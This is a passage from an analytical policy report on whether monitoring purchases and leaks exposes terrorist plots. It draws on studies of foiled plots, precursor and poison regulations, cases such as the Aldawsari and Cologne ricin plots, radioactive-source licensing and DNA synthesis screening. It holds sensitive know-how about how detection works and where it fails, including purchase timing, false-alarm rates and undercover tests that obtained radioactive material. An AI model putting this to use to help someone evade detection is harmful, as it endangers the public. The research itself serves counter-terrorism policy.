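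The second row gives more support to the argument for detection. None of the 13 plots discovered at the acquisition stage reached implementation, so the authorities had enough time to act in those cases. But 13 is a small number, and more than twice as many plots stayed hidden until the attacker had begun carrying them out.

Purchases mattered even less as a first sign in the 68 plots that Strom and colleagues studied. Reports of someone acquiring or storing materials, or stockpiling weapons, "never constituted an initial clue." The researchers said it was unclear why, given that most attacks require such things. Sellers do sometimes report a buyer who turns out to be planning an attack, but few such reports appear in these records.

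The zero depends partly on how Strom and colleagues classified cases. When a plotter asks an informant posing as a sympathiser for explosives, they count it as solicitation, although the plotter was also trying to acquire something. The French extremist who tried to buy rifles and explosives in Ukraine would probably have counted as a tip. If all 12 approaches to agents and informants were counted as attempts at acquisition, along with the six cases in which police were investigating robberies, thefts or similar crimes, then 18 of the 68 discoveries, or 26 per cent, would have begun with acquisition. Even this generous figure gives little support to sales controls, because it consists of approaches to people who were already working with the police and crimes that the police were already investigating.

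Materials were much more useful as confirmation than as initial clues. In half of the 68 cases, the initial clue wasn't enough to justify a full investigation, so officers first had to search premises or watch suspects. They often found weapons, explosives or bomb components. Officers who already had a suspect could also see the significance of a purchase that would have meant little to a shopkeeper.

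### Does more preparation mean more failure?

If the detection argument is right, plots with more steps should fail more often. Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues tested this in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, using the American Terrorism Study, a database built mainly from the federal court records of people indicted after FBI terrorism investigations. ("Precursor" in the title means an act of preparation, not a product.) Their sample contained 550 incidents between 1980 and October 2016, although the number with usable data varied by comparison.

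| Feature of the plot | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| 0–2 known preparatory acts | 32% |
| 3–5 | 42% |
| 6 or more | 72% |
| Planned for up to 20 days | 24% |
| 21–95 days | 51% |
| 96–285 days | 52% |
| 286 days or more | 53% |
| Least sophisticated weapon or method | 21% |
| Moderately sophisticated | 53% |
| Most sophisticated | 49% |
| One offender | 49% |
| Two or three | 46% |
| Four or more | 35% |

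The top rows fit the prediction well, but some of the causation may be reversed. Prosecutors and investigators learn far more about a plot they have watched for months than about one they reconstruct after an explosion, so foiled plots will tend to have more known preparatory acts even if the plotters did no more than anyone else. Undercover work also adds preparatory acts. Smith and colleagues found recorded meetings in 29 per cent of single-offender incidents, and these were with undercover officers or with people who didn't realise what they were helping with. Failure here also includes plots that went wrong without intervention, which is more likely with a complicated weapon.

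Planning time shows a different pattern. The failure rate doubles once planning lasts longer than about three weeks, then hardly changes, even for plots that took most of a year. If plotters ran a constant risk of discovery each month, as in the invented example used earlier to compare a one-year project with a three-month one, the rate should keep rising. One possible explanation is that long plots involve little activity until near the end. Smith and colleagues found that 44 per cent of dated preparatory acts took place in the final month before the incident and 67 per cent in the final three months. Another is that people who can sustain a long plot are more careful. Either way, these figures suggest that shortening a project from a year to three months would reduce an attacker's risk of detection by less than a constant monthly risk implies, but shortening it to under three weeks might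 reduce that risk a great deal.

Plotters in four of the five ideological groups in the study also obtained or stored their materials late, after almost every other kind of preparation. Smith and colleagues describe this as the behaviour that signals an imminent attack. In an exploratory analysis, environmental extremists acquired weapons or explosives a median of 12 days before the incident, while plotters linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda acquired them a median of 113 days before it. The time police have to respond to a seller's warning might therefore vary widely.

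Smith and colleagues expected larger groups to fail more often because more people could accidentally reveal the plan, but the last three rows of the table contradict this. Other collections of plots support their expectation. Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30 per cent of plots by individuals reached execution, compared with 16 per cent of those by groups. START classed 14 per cent of its plots as the work of true "lone wolves", and about 63 per cent of the definite and possible lone-wolf cases had at least some success.

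Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of cases. Environmental extremists usually acted with others, used simple methods and succeeded 78 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues included their attacks, but Strom and colleagues left out small-scale attacks on property, and so excluded many of the groups that succeeded. Plots linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or Islamic State failed about 75 per cent of the time, and many of them involved only one person. The apparent effect of group size may therefore have more to do with what different movements attempt and how closely the FBI watches them.

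Some acts of preparation are more revealing than others, which a simple count doesn't show. *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2019) used the same database, for 1972 to 2013, to test whether the 16 categories of behaviour in a national scheme for reporting suspicious activity predicted interdiction. Making threats, scouting targets, and recruiting or raising money each predicted it. Misrepresentation, which includes making and using false documents, was more common in plots that succeeded.

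Threats and recruitment involve telling someone, which fits the pattern in the other studies. Scouting is harder to interpret, because a report of possible scouting was the first clue in only one of the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues*. Scouting could still predict interdiction, despite rarely alerting police to a plot, if police usually see a suspect scouting a target after something else has led them to that person.

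### Leakage

Many plots come to light because somebody talks. Lone actors have no accomplices to give them away, which should make them much harder to find, but many tell other people about their plans. Published figures for this "leakage" range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, largely because researchers count different things. Spaaij and Hamm (2015), in *Key Issues and Research Agendas in Lone Wolf Terrorism*, found considerable problems of definition, method and inference across the research on lone actors more generally.

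The share of lone actors who give warning of an attack depends heavily on what counts as a warning. *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Schuurman and colleagues in which 86 per cent of lone actors had told others about their extremist beliefs, 58 per cent had indicated that they were involved in violent activity, and 26 per cent had shared specific details of their plans. Statements of belief are of little use to the police, who can't investigate everyone with extreme opinions. Specific details of a plan come closest to a warning that somebody could act on.

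Whether a leak exposes a plot also depends on who hears it. McBride and colleagues cite a study by Rose and Morrison in which 84 per cent of lone actors leaked, but most of that sample were jihadists who had confided in other jihadists. A confidant who seems to share the plotter's aims is unlikely to tell the police unless they are an informant.

McBride and colleagues' own database is newer and covers 319 people who carried out domestic terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020, alone or in groups. It excludes Islamist attackers, whom the researchers did not regard as domestically motivated. Under a narrow definition of leakage, covering warnings, threats, announcements and social media posts about the attack, 32 per cent of the attackers had leaked. The figure was 60 per cent under a broad definition that added signs such as extremist symbols or an obsessive interest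 in firearms or mass violence, which would produce many false positives. Even the narrow definition includes posts made during the attack, when it was too late to prevent it.

Unlike the plotters in most other studies, these attackers were not stopped in time. The database leaves out people whose leakage led to an early arrest, so 32 per cent probably understates how often would-be attackers leak. A sample made up mostly of arrested plotters probably overstates it, since their talking may be why they were caught.

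The rates also varied by ideology. On the narrow definition, 79 per cent of male-supremacist attackers had leaked, compared with 22 per cent of environmental and animal-rights extremists and 27 per cent of people with no identifiable ideology. Attackers with closer ties to a group were more likely to leak, but this explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. McBride and colleagues also found that 61.5 per cent of attackers had dealt with the police, mental-health services, teachers or similar professionals before the attack, though this contact may not have revealed anything about a plan.

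### How long lone actors last

*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reported that lone actors went an average of more than 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. If these figures measured time spent preparing, they would suggest that lone actors escape notice for years while they prepare, which would weaken the case for relying on detection.

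The average of 1,900 days for lone actors is not evidence that they can prepare undisturbed for longer, because it measures time until arrest, not until the attack. Someone who bombs a building after a month of preparation and avoids capture for five years would count as having lasted more than five years. The brief that reported the average also found no difference between lone actors and groups in the length of planning. The average also rests on few people, since lone actors made up 6 per cent of 314 indicted offenders, or about 19. *The Longevity of American Terrorists*, a later report on the same database by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, found the relationship between acting alone and lasting longer "to be spurious".

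Lone actors did leave fewer recorded traces. The 2015 brief counted 2.5 preparatory acts per incident for them and 8.4 for groups, many of which were meetings. Schuurman and Carthy found that lone actors also tend to have fewer previous criminal offences than terrorists in groups, so the police have fewer chances to come across a plot while investigating something else. But *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2019), which draws on a three-year project, concluded that most lone actors are not especially stealthy or capable, and that they depend on contacts with radical circles, online or in person, for both motive and capability. People in those circles might hear about the plan.

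*The Longevity of American Terrorists* also reports that offenders of all kinds now remain free for much less time. Those who began between 1976 and 1982 remained free for an average of 2,230 days, compared with 142 days for those who began under the FBI guidelines of the late 2000s. Smith and colleagues partly credit rules that let agents investigate earlier and monitor suspects for longer. The fall may be real, but the method exaggerates it because the data end in 2015 and include only people the authorities had identified. Someone who started in 2012 could therefore appear only if they were caught quickly.

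### What share of plots do the authorities stop?

Strom and colleagues estimate that the United States stops about 80 per cent of plots intended to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. START reports that 82 per cent of the jihadist plots in its data were wholly or partly foiled. In the American Terrorism Study, only 42 per cent of incidents failed for any reason.

Most of this difference probably reflects which plots each collection includes. Strom and colleagues found more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had stopped beforehand. The researchers excluded these attacks, partly because police give such crimes lower priority and the press barely covers them. Adding 135 such attacks to the 86 plots in the study would lower the share stopped from 79 per cent to 31 per cent. The exclusion is reasonable for a study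 of lethal plots, but it means that the 79 per cent figure describes the attacks to which the authorities devote most effort and can't be applied to attacks in general.

Every collection is missing the plots that nobody hears about. Dahl could find only nine that the plotters had called off, and there must be many more, perhaps including some that ended when a seller refused to supply the plotter. Attackers whom the police never identify are missing too, which makes detection look better than it is. McBride and colleagues could not find a named perpetrator for 237 of the 599 attacks in their period, or about 40 per cent, so nothing is known about how those attackers prepared or whether they told anyone. All three studies that counted foiled plots relied on public sources, and their researchers acknowledge leaving out successes known only to intelligence agencies.

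Stings inflate the number of foiled plots. Twelve of the plots in START's collection reached implementation even though the authorities had known about them since the plotters first communicated their intention. In most of these, undercover officers supplied harmless weapons and waited for the suspect to collect them or try to set them off. Some of these suspects might never have found a real weapon elsewhere, and if so, their plots shouldn't be counted in *d*.

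The same doubt applies to very early arrests. Dahl discusses six men from Lackawanna, New York, whom the FBI arrested in 2002 after they had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The government presented the case as a major success, but investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack. But removing doubtful cases need not change the overall rate much. In *Building on Clues*, the share of plots stopped would fall only from 79 to 76 per cent if all 12 plots that began with an approach to an agent or informant were excluded.

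Dahl admits that collections of only failed plots have another weakness. They can't show whether similar clues also preceded successful attacks. *Building on Clues* suggests that they often did. Strom and colleagues found references to clues that could have exposed the plot in seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead. A tip therefore doesn't guarantee that a plot will be stopped, and the share of foiled plots that began with a tip doesn't measure how often tips lead to foiled plots.

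These records are also a poor guide to unusual weapons. Of the 86 plots in *Building on Clues*, 65 were conventional attacks such as bombings and mass shootings, 14 were aimed at particular people, and only seven involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Almost half of START's plots involved explosives and almost a third were armed assaults. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots, and armed assaults among the successful ones. Smith and colleagues put biological weapons in the same "most sophisticated" category as projectile weapons and aircraft, so the category's 49 per cent failure rate does not measure how often biological plots fail.

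The attacks in these collections all date from 2020 or earlier, so they also predate the widespread use of AI chatbots. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots, the plotters approached an apparent sympathiser who turned out to be an informant. If plotters can get advice from an AI system, as Kempkey and colleagues expect, some may no longer need to make such approaches. But a chatbot can't hand over explosives or take part in an attack. The published counts don't separate requests for advice from requests for these other kinds of help, so it is unclear how many of the 12 plots would have escaped notice.

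## Does tracing purchases stop attacks with explosives, poisons or radioactive material?

Sellers seldom supplied the first clue to the plots in these collections. Many governments regulate the sale of precursors, and their rules may have benefits that the collections don't show, because they seldom include buyers who gave up after a refusal. Official assessments of the rules fill a little of this gap, as do individual cases in which a purchase did or did not expose a plotter.

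### Four ways to control a purchase

Governments mainly use bans, licences, record-keeping and sellers' reports of suspicious transactions. A ban stops shops selling a product to any private buyer, so shop assistants don't have to judge customers' motives. People with ordinary uses for the product have to find a substitute or do without, and the police learn about a would-be attacker only if that person asks for the product anyway and the shop tells them.

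Under a licensing scheme, private buyers must apply to the authorities before buying the product. Officials can check an applicant's identity, criminal record and reasons, using records that shopkeepers cannot see. Such schemes usually also make it an offence to possess the product without a licence, so police who find it in someone's garage can arrest an unlicensed owner without proving that they planned an attack. This makes it easier to satisfy the fourth premise of the detection argument, that somebody acts in time.

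Record-keeping means the seller notes who bought what, usually after checking the buyer's identification. A new entry rarely alerts anyone, because nobody has a reason to look at that name yet. The records become useful later, when a tip has produced a suspect and officers want to know what that person has been buying. This fits Strom and colleagues' finding that materials more often confirmed a suspicion than started one.

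Reporting suspicious transactions depends on the seller's judgement. It is the only one of these tools designed mainly to give the police new information.

In the formula used earlier, refusing a sale mostly lowers *s*, the share of attackers who could finish if left alone, while a report raises *d*, the share of capable attackers whom somebody stops. Bans are therefore as much about making an attack difficult as about noticing it. A buyer whom a shop has refused but not reported is still free and still wants to attack.

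### Rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) combines all four tools. It replaced a 2013 law and has applied since February 2021. Shops may not sell the most sensitive precursors to the public unless the member state runs a licensing scheme. Before granting a licence, authorities must do a security screening that includes a criminal background check, as EUbusiness reported when the rules took effect. Businesses can still buy these products, but sellers must verify that a business customer is genuine and record the check.

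The reporting duty covers a longer list of products. Sellers and online marketplaces must have procedures for spotting suspicious transactions, may refuse them, and must report them within 24 hours. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), the duty is meant to apply throughout the supply chain, so wholesalers as well as shops must report suspicious orders.

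Great Britain introduced licensing in 2014 to comply with the earlier EU law, and kept it after leaving the EU. Since May 2015 a single system has covered both explosives precursors and poisons. Shoppers need a Home Office licence to buy the most dangerous products in either group, according to Suffolk County Council's *The Sale Of Poisons*. Businesses must report suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances. They have 24 hours to report losses, according to police guidance from ProtectUK.

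The UK government has tightened the rules since then. After the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, it promised to get better at detecting terrorists' use of such materials. In December 2021, a month after a bomb exploded in a taxi in Liverpool, it proposed stronger controls. New regulations came into force in October 2023, according to the government's *Explosives precursors and poisons* (2023). A Home Office guide (2026) sets out the current duties of suppliers, professional users and the public.

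The United States has no equivalent single scheme. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the American rules in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). Federal controls concentrated on importing, manufacturing, storing and transporting chemicals in bulk, and several agencies shared enforcement. States and localities added their own rules. The committee thought the combined rules lacked coherence and confused the businesses that had to comply.

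The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2007, dealt with theft and diversion from chemical sites rather than sales in shops. It required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards and submit to inspections. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Its legal authority expired on 28 July that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House of Representatives had voted by 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, which then stalled in the Senate.

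The programme has not returned. Site owners now decide for themselves what security they need, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The responsible agency offers voluntary help, but it has cut back many of those services, and its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

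The lapse also ended the vetting of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. The vetting scheme had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or roughly one in 38,000. It cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or around $300,000 per match, not counting what the companies spent. A match isn't proof of a plot, and someone who knew about the vetting may never have applied for a job, so neither figure is good evidence of how many attacks the vetting prevented. GAO recommended that the department offer voluntary vetting, but the department disagreed, saying it no longer had the necessary legal framework.

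### Have the rules reduced attacks?

Official assessments offer very little evidence on whether tracing purchases stops attacks. In a report on the 2019 Regulation, the European Commission calls it a "key instrument" that prevents terrorists and criminals from acquiring precursors. That statement describes the Regulation's purpose without measuring its results. The report also names five attacks in the EU in which terrorists used homemade explosives, from Paris in 2015 to Lyon in 2019. All five took place after the earlier EU law began to apply in September 2014. There might have been more attacks without that law, so the list doesn't prove that it failed, and the EU later tightened the rules.

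The European Union's evaluation of the Regulation, due by February 2026, may give a fuller answer. The European Commission asked businesses and others about the Regulation's effectiveness, its costs, its effect on fundamental rights and the threat from other precursors in a consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, that has since closed. The Commission does not appear to have published its conclusions.

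The National Academies committee looked at Europe's experience under the earlier law, when countries could choose between bans, licences and registers of buyers. Preliminary evidence suggested that the controls had reduced the amount of precursors on the market and made it easier for authorities to investigate suspicious incidents. Businesses and users suffered some adverse effects. Both benefits could plausibly lead to fewer attacks, but neither shows that attacks fell, and the market may have shrunk mostly because harmless customers stopped buying.

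The committee set out four options for the United States: a ban, a licence, a register, or what it called "business as usual plus", meaning existing rules with more outreach, training and reporting. It didn't choose between them. It concluded that any of the four might or might not do more good than harm, and it wanted a more rigorous analysis before the government regulated. But it recommended that any new control cover several chemicals and concentrate on retail sales.

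The committee preferred a broad control because of displacement, meaning that attackers switch to something else. In Northern Ireland, the authorities responded to particular bombings by controlling individual chemicals, and the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and went on causing as much damage as before. The committee also pointed out that most explosives incidents in the United States did not involve homemade explosives, and that attackers can turn to knives, guns or vehicles. However, an attacker who switches from a bomb to a knife will probably kill fewer people, even though the attack has not been stopped.

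When ministers were adding chemicals to the British list in 2018, the UK government (2018) put the costs at £0.5 million and the benefits at zero. The zero does not show that the controls are useless, because shops record no savings when an attack is prevented, and officials would have needed an estimate of the number of attacks prevented to count any other benefit.

Even a government that collected good data would struggle to produce such an estimate. In an invented example, a country suffers ten bombings with homemade explosives in the five years before a new rule and five in the five years after. The rule may have halved the danger, but if the danger had not changed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. Serious attacks are so rare that a single country might need decades to be sure of even a large effect, and much else would change in that time.

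The lapse of the American chemical programme might have allowed another kind of comparison, since inspectors had years of records on what they found at each site. But the agency told GAO in 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO looked into using the old inspection data itself and decided they were no longer reliable, because nobody was maintaining them properly.

### How a supplier exposed Khalid Aldawsari

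The clearest success for purchase monitoring came in 2011, when the United States relied heavily on voluntary reporting. Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, ordered a chemical from Carolina Biological Supply, a North Carolina company. He placed the order on 30 January, according to *Tripping Up Terrorists*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Carolina Biological Supply delivered such orders only to businesses, and he was an individual buyer.

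On 1 February the company reported the order to the FBI. A freight company that was supposed to hold the parcel for him also became suspicious, sent the goods back and called the police. The ABA Journal's *'Lone Wolf' Saudi, Studying in Texas, Is Charged in Alleged Explosives Plot* dates that call to the same day. The two businesses noticed the order independently, in about two days.

According to the Justice Department's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012), the supplier then questioned Aldawsari, who lied about who he was and why he wanted the chemical. He grew frustrated, cancelled the order and placed another with a different company. The report to the FBI led to him being stopped; refusing the sale would not have been enough, because he was still trying to buy the chemical.

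Agents put him under surveillance and searched his flat while he was out. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Saudi student plotted attack on Bush's Dallas home, FBI says* reported that within weeks the agents had traced his other online purchases and found his extremist posts. They also found laboratory equipment, a journal, and emails he had sent himself with instructions and lists of possible targets, including dams, nuclear power plants and the Dallas home of former President George W. Bush. He wrote in the journal that he had sought a particular scholarship because it would bring him directly to the United States and help pay for an attack.

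The FBI arrested him on 23 February, 22 days after the first report, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Terror Plot Prevented by Vigilant Citizen And Fast-Moving Investigation by JTTF* (2011). A jury convicted him in June 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

It is less clear how close he was to having a bomb. ASIS International writes that he had everything he needed. Prosecutors said only that he had obtained, or taken a substantial step towards obtaining, most of the ingredients and equipment. The authorities had less time to spare if ASIS is right, but in both accounts they reached him before he had built anything.

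All four premises of the detection argument held in this case. It is better evidence than the sale in Ukraine because Aldawsari relied on instructions published online. Better instructions would not have made the supplier less suspicious if Aldawsari still had to place the same order. He was also acting alone, and the US Attorney thought he might well have escaped notice without the businesses' reports.

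But he had already bought other chemicals in December 2010. Each purchase gave a seller a chance to report him, so instructions that required fewer purchases would have made him harder to catch.

### The cost of false alarms

Carolina Biological Supply knew to call the FBI because of Operation Tripwire, which the bureau had launched in 2003. Agents contact businesses in about 30 industries, preferably in person, and leave cards describing purchases and behaviour that should raise questions. They encourage staff to talk to customers and to call the nearest counter-terrorism task force if something seems wrong.

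In May 2010 a large hardware shop near Richmond, Virginia, reported four people who had bought its entire stock of one product. A second chain then reported the same people, as did the owner of a small independent shop, whom they had asked for as much of it as he could get. The FBI set up a command post and began a major investigation, but the four were making synthetic cannabis.

Michael Clancy, the FBI official who ran the Richmond task force at the time, regards this as a success because the shops knew whom to call. He is right in that the first shop had received Tripwire's cards, all three sellers recognised an unusual pattern, and their reports exposed a real crime. But the reports were a false warning of terrorism, and the agreement between the shops did not make that warning more reliable. All three had seen a group buying a great deal of one product, as bombers would have done, but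 so did these drug makers. Reports from more shops could have established the purchases beyond doubt without showing what they were for.

The number of false alarms depends mostly on how many ordinary people buy the product. Suppose that ten attackers a year each make one purchase, and that sellers report nine of those purchases and wrongly report one in every thousand innocent ones. These figures are invented and overstate how accurate sellers are.

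| Innocent purchases in a year | False reports | Reports about attackers | Chance that a given report concerns an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9 | About 1 in 112 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 9 | About 1 in 7 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 9 | About 4 in 5 |

The top row resembles a common household product. If police investigated every report about it, they would spend most of their time on harmless people. The middle row shows what might happen if a licence requirement removed most private buyers from the market. Sellers are no better at spotting attackers than in the top row, but each report is far more likely to concern one. This supports combining licences with reports, as the EU does, although it assumes that attackers still try to buy the product openly.

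If wider access to information doubled the number of attackers to 20, the top row would contain 18 true reports and still about 1,000 false ones, so the police would have hardly any extra work. Reports are more likely to overwhelm the police if publicity about AI and weapons makes sellers nervous enough to report two or three innocent purchases in every thousand.

Clancy told ASIS International that the FBI follows up every lead, "even the ones that sound absolutely harmless", because people can move from vague ambition to planning an attack within days. He could not give the cost, because Tripwire has no separate line in the FBI's budget. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, objected that following every lead ignores probability and cost. He put an American's annual risk of being killed by a terrorist at one in 3.5 million and the risk of being murdered at one in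 22,000, and thought the money would do more good if the police spent it solving murders.

James Carafano, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the tip the police ignore may be the one that matters. But that argument would justify following up any tip, however much work it took, and it doesn't help a task force with more tips than agents choose among them. A separate problem with Mueller's comparison is that the terrorism figure measures the risk with programmes like Tripwire in place, so it can't show what the risk would be without them.

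The FBI tends to add industries to its list after a plot involves them. It added hobby shops after arresting a Massachusetts man who had planned, with undercover agents posing as accomplices, to attack the Pentagon with model aircraft. Learning from past plots is sensible, but it leaves sellers best prepared for attacks that somebody has already tried.

British police also value such reports. When ministers announced changes to the British rules, Matt Jukes, then head of counter-terrorism policing, said that information from the public and businesses plays a vital role every year, as Sims reported in the trade magazine *Security Matters*. His statement covered tips of every kind, so it doesn't show how many came from sellers or how many of those led police to a plot.

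### Palm Springs

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and set it off. He killed himself and injured four other people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Federal investigators said he believed people should not be born without their consent.

In June the authorities arrested Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state who they said shared these views. In the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors alleged that Park had sent Bartkus large amounts of an explosives precursor shortly before staying with him from 25 January to 8 February, and had paid for another shipment days before the bombing. They said the two men ran experiments in a detached garage during the visit.

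Investigators also obtained records from an AI chat application. They showed that Bartkus had researched explosives three days before Park arrived and almost four months before the attack. The Justice Department did not identify the application or describe its answers. Bartkus could have found information elsewhere, as Aldawsari had, and Park was allegedly already sending materials, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI system gave him any help he would not otherwise have had.

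Park died in federal custody weeks after prosecutors charged him, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* (2025). No court tested the allegations. If they are accurate, Bartkus left traces while learning, acquiring materials and practising, and investigators reconstructed all three stages afterwards. The second premise of the detection argument would then hold in this case, but nobody who could have stopped the attack connected the traces beforehand.

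Lack of time doesn't explain this. Prosecutors dated Park's purchases and shipments from October 2022 to May 2025, while the FBI investigated and arrested Aldawsari in just over three weeks. The main difference seems to be that a supplier found Aldawsari's order strange. The Justice Department did not say whether any seller had reported Park. It is also impossible to know whether a European-style licence would have made a difference. An official might have refused the application, or might have approved it after seeing a clean record and a plausible reason.

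Two cases are too few to give a detection rate. But they show that, under much the same national rules, an attacker acquiring materials can be exposed or missed depending on whether the employee who sees the order finds it odd.

### Poisons and the Cologne plot

Poisons can be harder to monitor than explosives, because the amounts may be small and the ingredients may look harmless. In June 2018 German police raided a flat in Cologne and arrested a Tunisian man, Sief Allah H., who had made the poison ricin. Federal prosecutors said he began buying what he needed online in mid-May and produced the toxin in June, according to Grieshaber and Rising of the Associated Press. The prosecutors did not yet know how he meant to spread it.

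A foreign intelligence service, rather than a seller, noticed his online orders and warned Germany. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy says the service was British and found the purchases through electronic surveillance, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of More Sophisticated IS-Inspired Attacks* attributes the warning to an American agency. German security officials had also received a tip from the public that he was probably a radicalised sympathiser of Islamic State. They presented the details to a joint working group on 11 June, and the police raided the flat the next day.

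The goods had ordinary uses, so a shop that sold one of them would have had little reason to worry. They became suspicious when somebody could see the orders together and connect them with a man whose sympathies had already caused concern. An intelligence service could do this, but European precursor law did not provide the same overview because it relies on sellers to judge the transactions they handle.

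Police arrested him about four weeks after his first known purchase, when he had made the poison but not yet used it. If the warning had taken another month to reach the right office, it might have come too late. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020, and his wife received eight years in 2021.

German law largely prevents domestic agencies from watching people's online activity, according to ASIS International's *German Authorities Detain Suspects*, so the country depends heavily on warnings from abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ricin's Round Two* describes how a later suspected ricin plot in Castrop-Rauxel revived the argument about that dependence. Purchases may still expose an attacker preparing a poison like ricin, but a government that wants to rely on tracing purchases has to accept a good deal of surveillance, either its own or an ally's.

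### Radioactive and nuclear material

The case for detection is strongest when the attacker needs something scarce that only licensed buyers can obtain. Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and companies use it to sterilise medical instruments, but households have no use for the sources that worry governments most. A supplier expects every customer to hold a licence and can check it with the regulator. The bottom row of the table above roughly represents such a market. Few people buy the product, so an unknown buyer stands out and officials can investigate nearly every doubtful order.

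Scarcity also makes it harder for attackers to switch materials. Someone who fails to buy one common precursor may use another, but a strong radioactive source has few substitutes, and a private person can't readily make one. Material for a nuclear weapon is even scarcer because governments and a small number of licensed operators guard it and keep detailed accounts of it. Better instructions wouldn't help a lone actor get any.

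Stopping attackers from buying radioactive material then depends on whether the licence checks work. The United States has tested these checks with investigators posing as dishonest buyers, which hardly anyone has done for ordinary precursors. In 2007, GAO reported that its undercover investigators had obtained a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reached agreements to buy a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. It carried out further covert tests for a report in 2016. In *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), named after a device that scatters radioactive material with conventional explosives, GAO reported that investigators had bought radioactive material from two American vendors.

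The NRC (2023) told GAO that its staff were drafting rules for how sellers must verify a licence, as the commission had ordered in December 2021. In a 2024 report, also called *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, GAO still asked Congress to order stronger verification and central tracking of more licences and materials, and the regulator neither agreed nor disagreed.

These tests come closer to measuring *d* than any count of arrests, because the auditors know how many attempts they made and which succeeded. The tests can't supply a national rate, because GAO made only a few attempts and its investigators may be calmer and more competent than most attackers. They are professionals who don't risk prison if a vendor becomes suspicious. But the investigators are a fair stand-in for the discreet, capable minority of attackers who matter most, and they succeeded repeatedly over 15 years in the market where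 sellers have the best chance of recognising a false customer.

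## Can preparation of a biological weapon be noticed?

Most of what a biological attacker would need is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Universities, hospitals, drug companies and food laboratories all buy incubators, freezers and nutrients for growing cells, so a seller has little reason to remember any one buyer. A vendor of radioactive sources, by contrast, has few customers and can ask the regulator about each of them.

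Quantity also gives less warning of a biological weapon. The hardware shops near Richmond became suspicious because four people wanted far more of one product than a normal customer would. An infectious agent reproduces, so an attacker who has a little can grow more without going back to a supplier. If the disease is contagious, even a small amount could be dangerous, because the number of deaths depends mainly on how the disease spreads from person to person. Tracking weight helps governments notice missing nuclear material, but it works poorly for something that grows.

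A biological attack may go unrecognised at first, because people fall ill days after exposure and the outbreak can look natural. Stopping a plot therefore requires noticing the attacker's purchases or laboratory work, unless the attacker tells someone about it.

Many governments license the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and vet the people who work there, much as they do for radioactive sources. Those controls depend on attackers needing to get a virus from an existing stock, but in 2002 researchers made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. Private organisations then began looking for ways to prevent misuse, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

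### What happens to an order for DNA

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA sends a company the sequence of letters they want, and the company makes it. Synthesis screening adds two checks. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order.

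Under US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, customers who pass material on should also verify the recipient, and everyone involved should keep records. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, should verify buyers and have sequences checked before the machine makes them.

Most matches are innocent, since vaccine developers and virologists need the same sequences that an attacker might want. The company asks for more information and ships the order if the answers satisfy it. Otherwise it can refuse the sale and tell the authorities.

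Sellers can infer more about a buyer's purpose from a DNA order than from an order for most precursors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers receive a million orders in a year and that 1,000 of them match a sequence of concern, including one from an attacker. If the customer check clears 990 of the 999 innocent buyers but not the attacker, ten doubtful orders remain, one of which is the attacker's. In the earlier example of a common household product, only about one report in 112 concerned an attacker. The result depends on the attacker failing the customer check, which is more likely for an outsider than for a scientist with a genuine post.

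Published tests have found uneven screening, and RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* also describes it.

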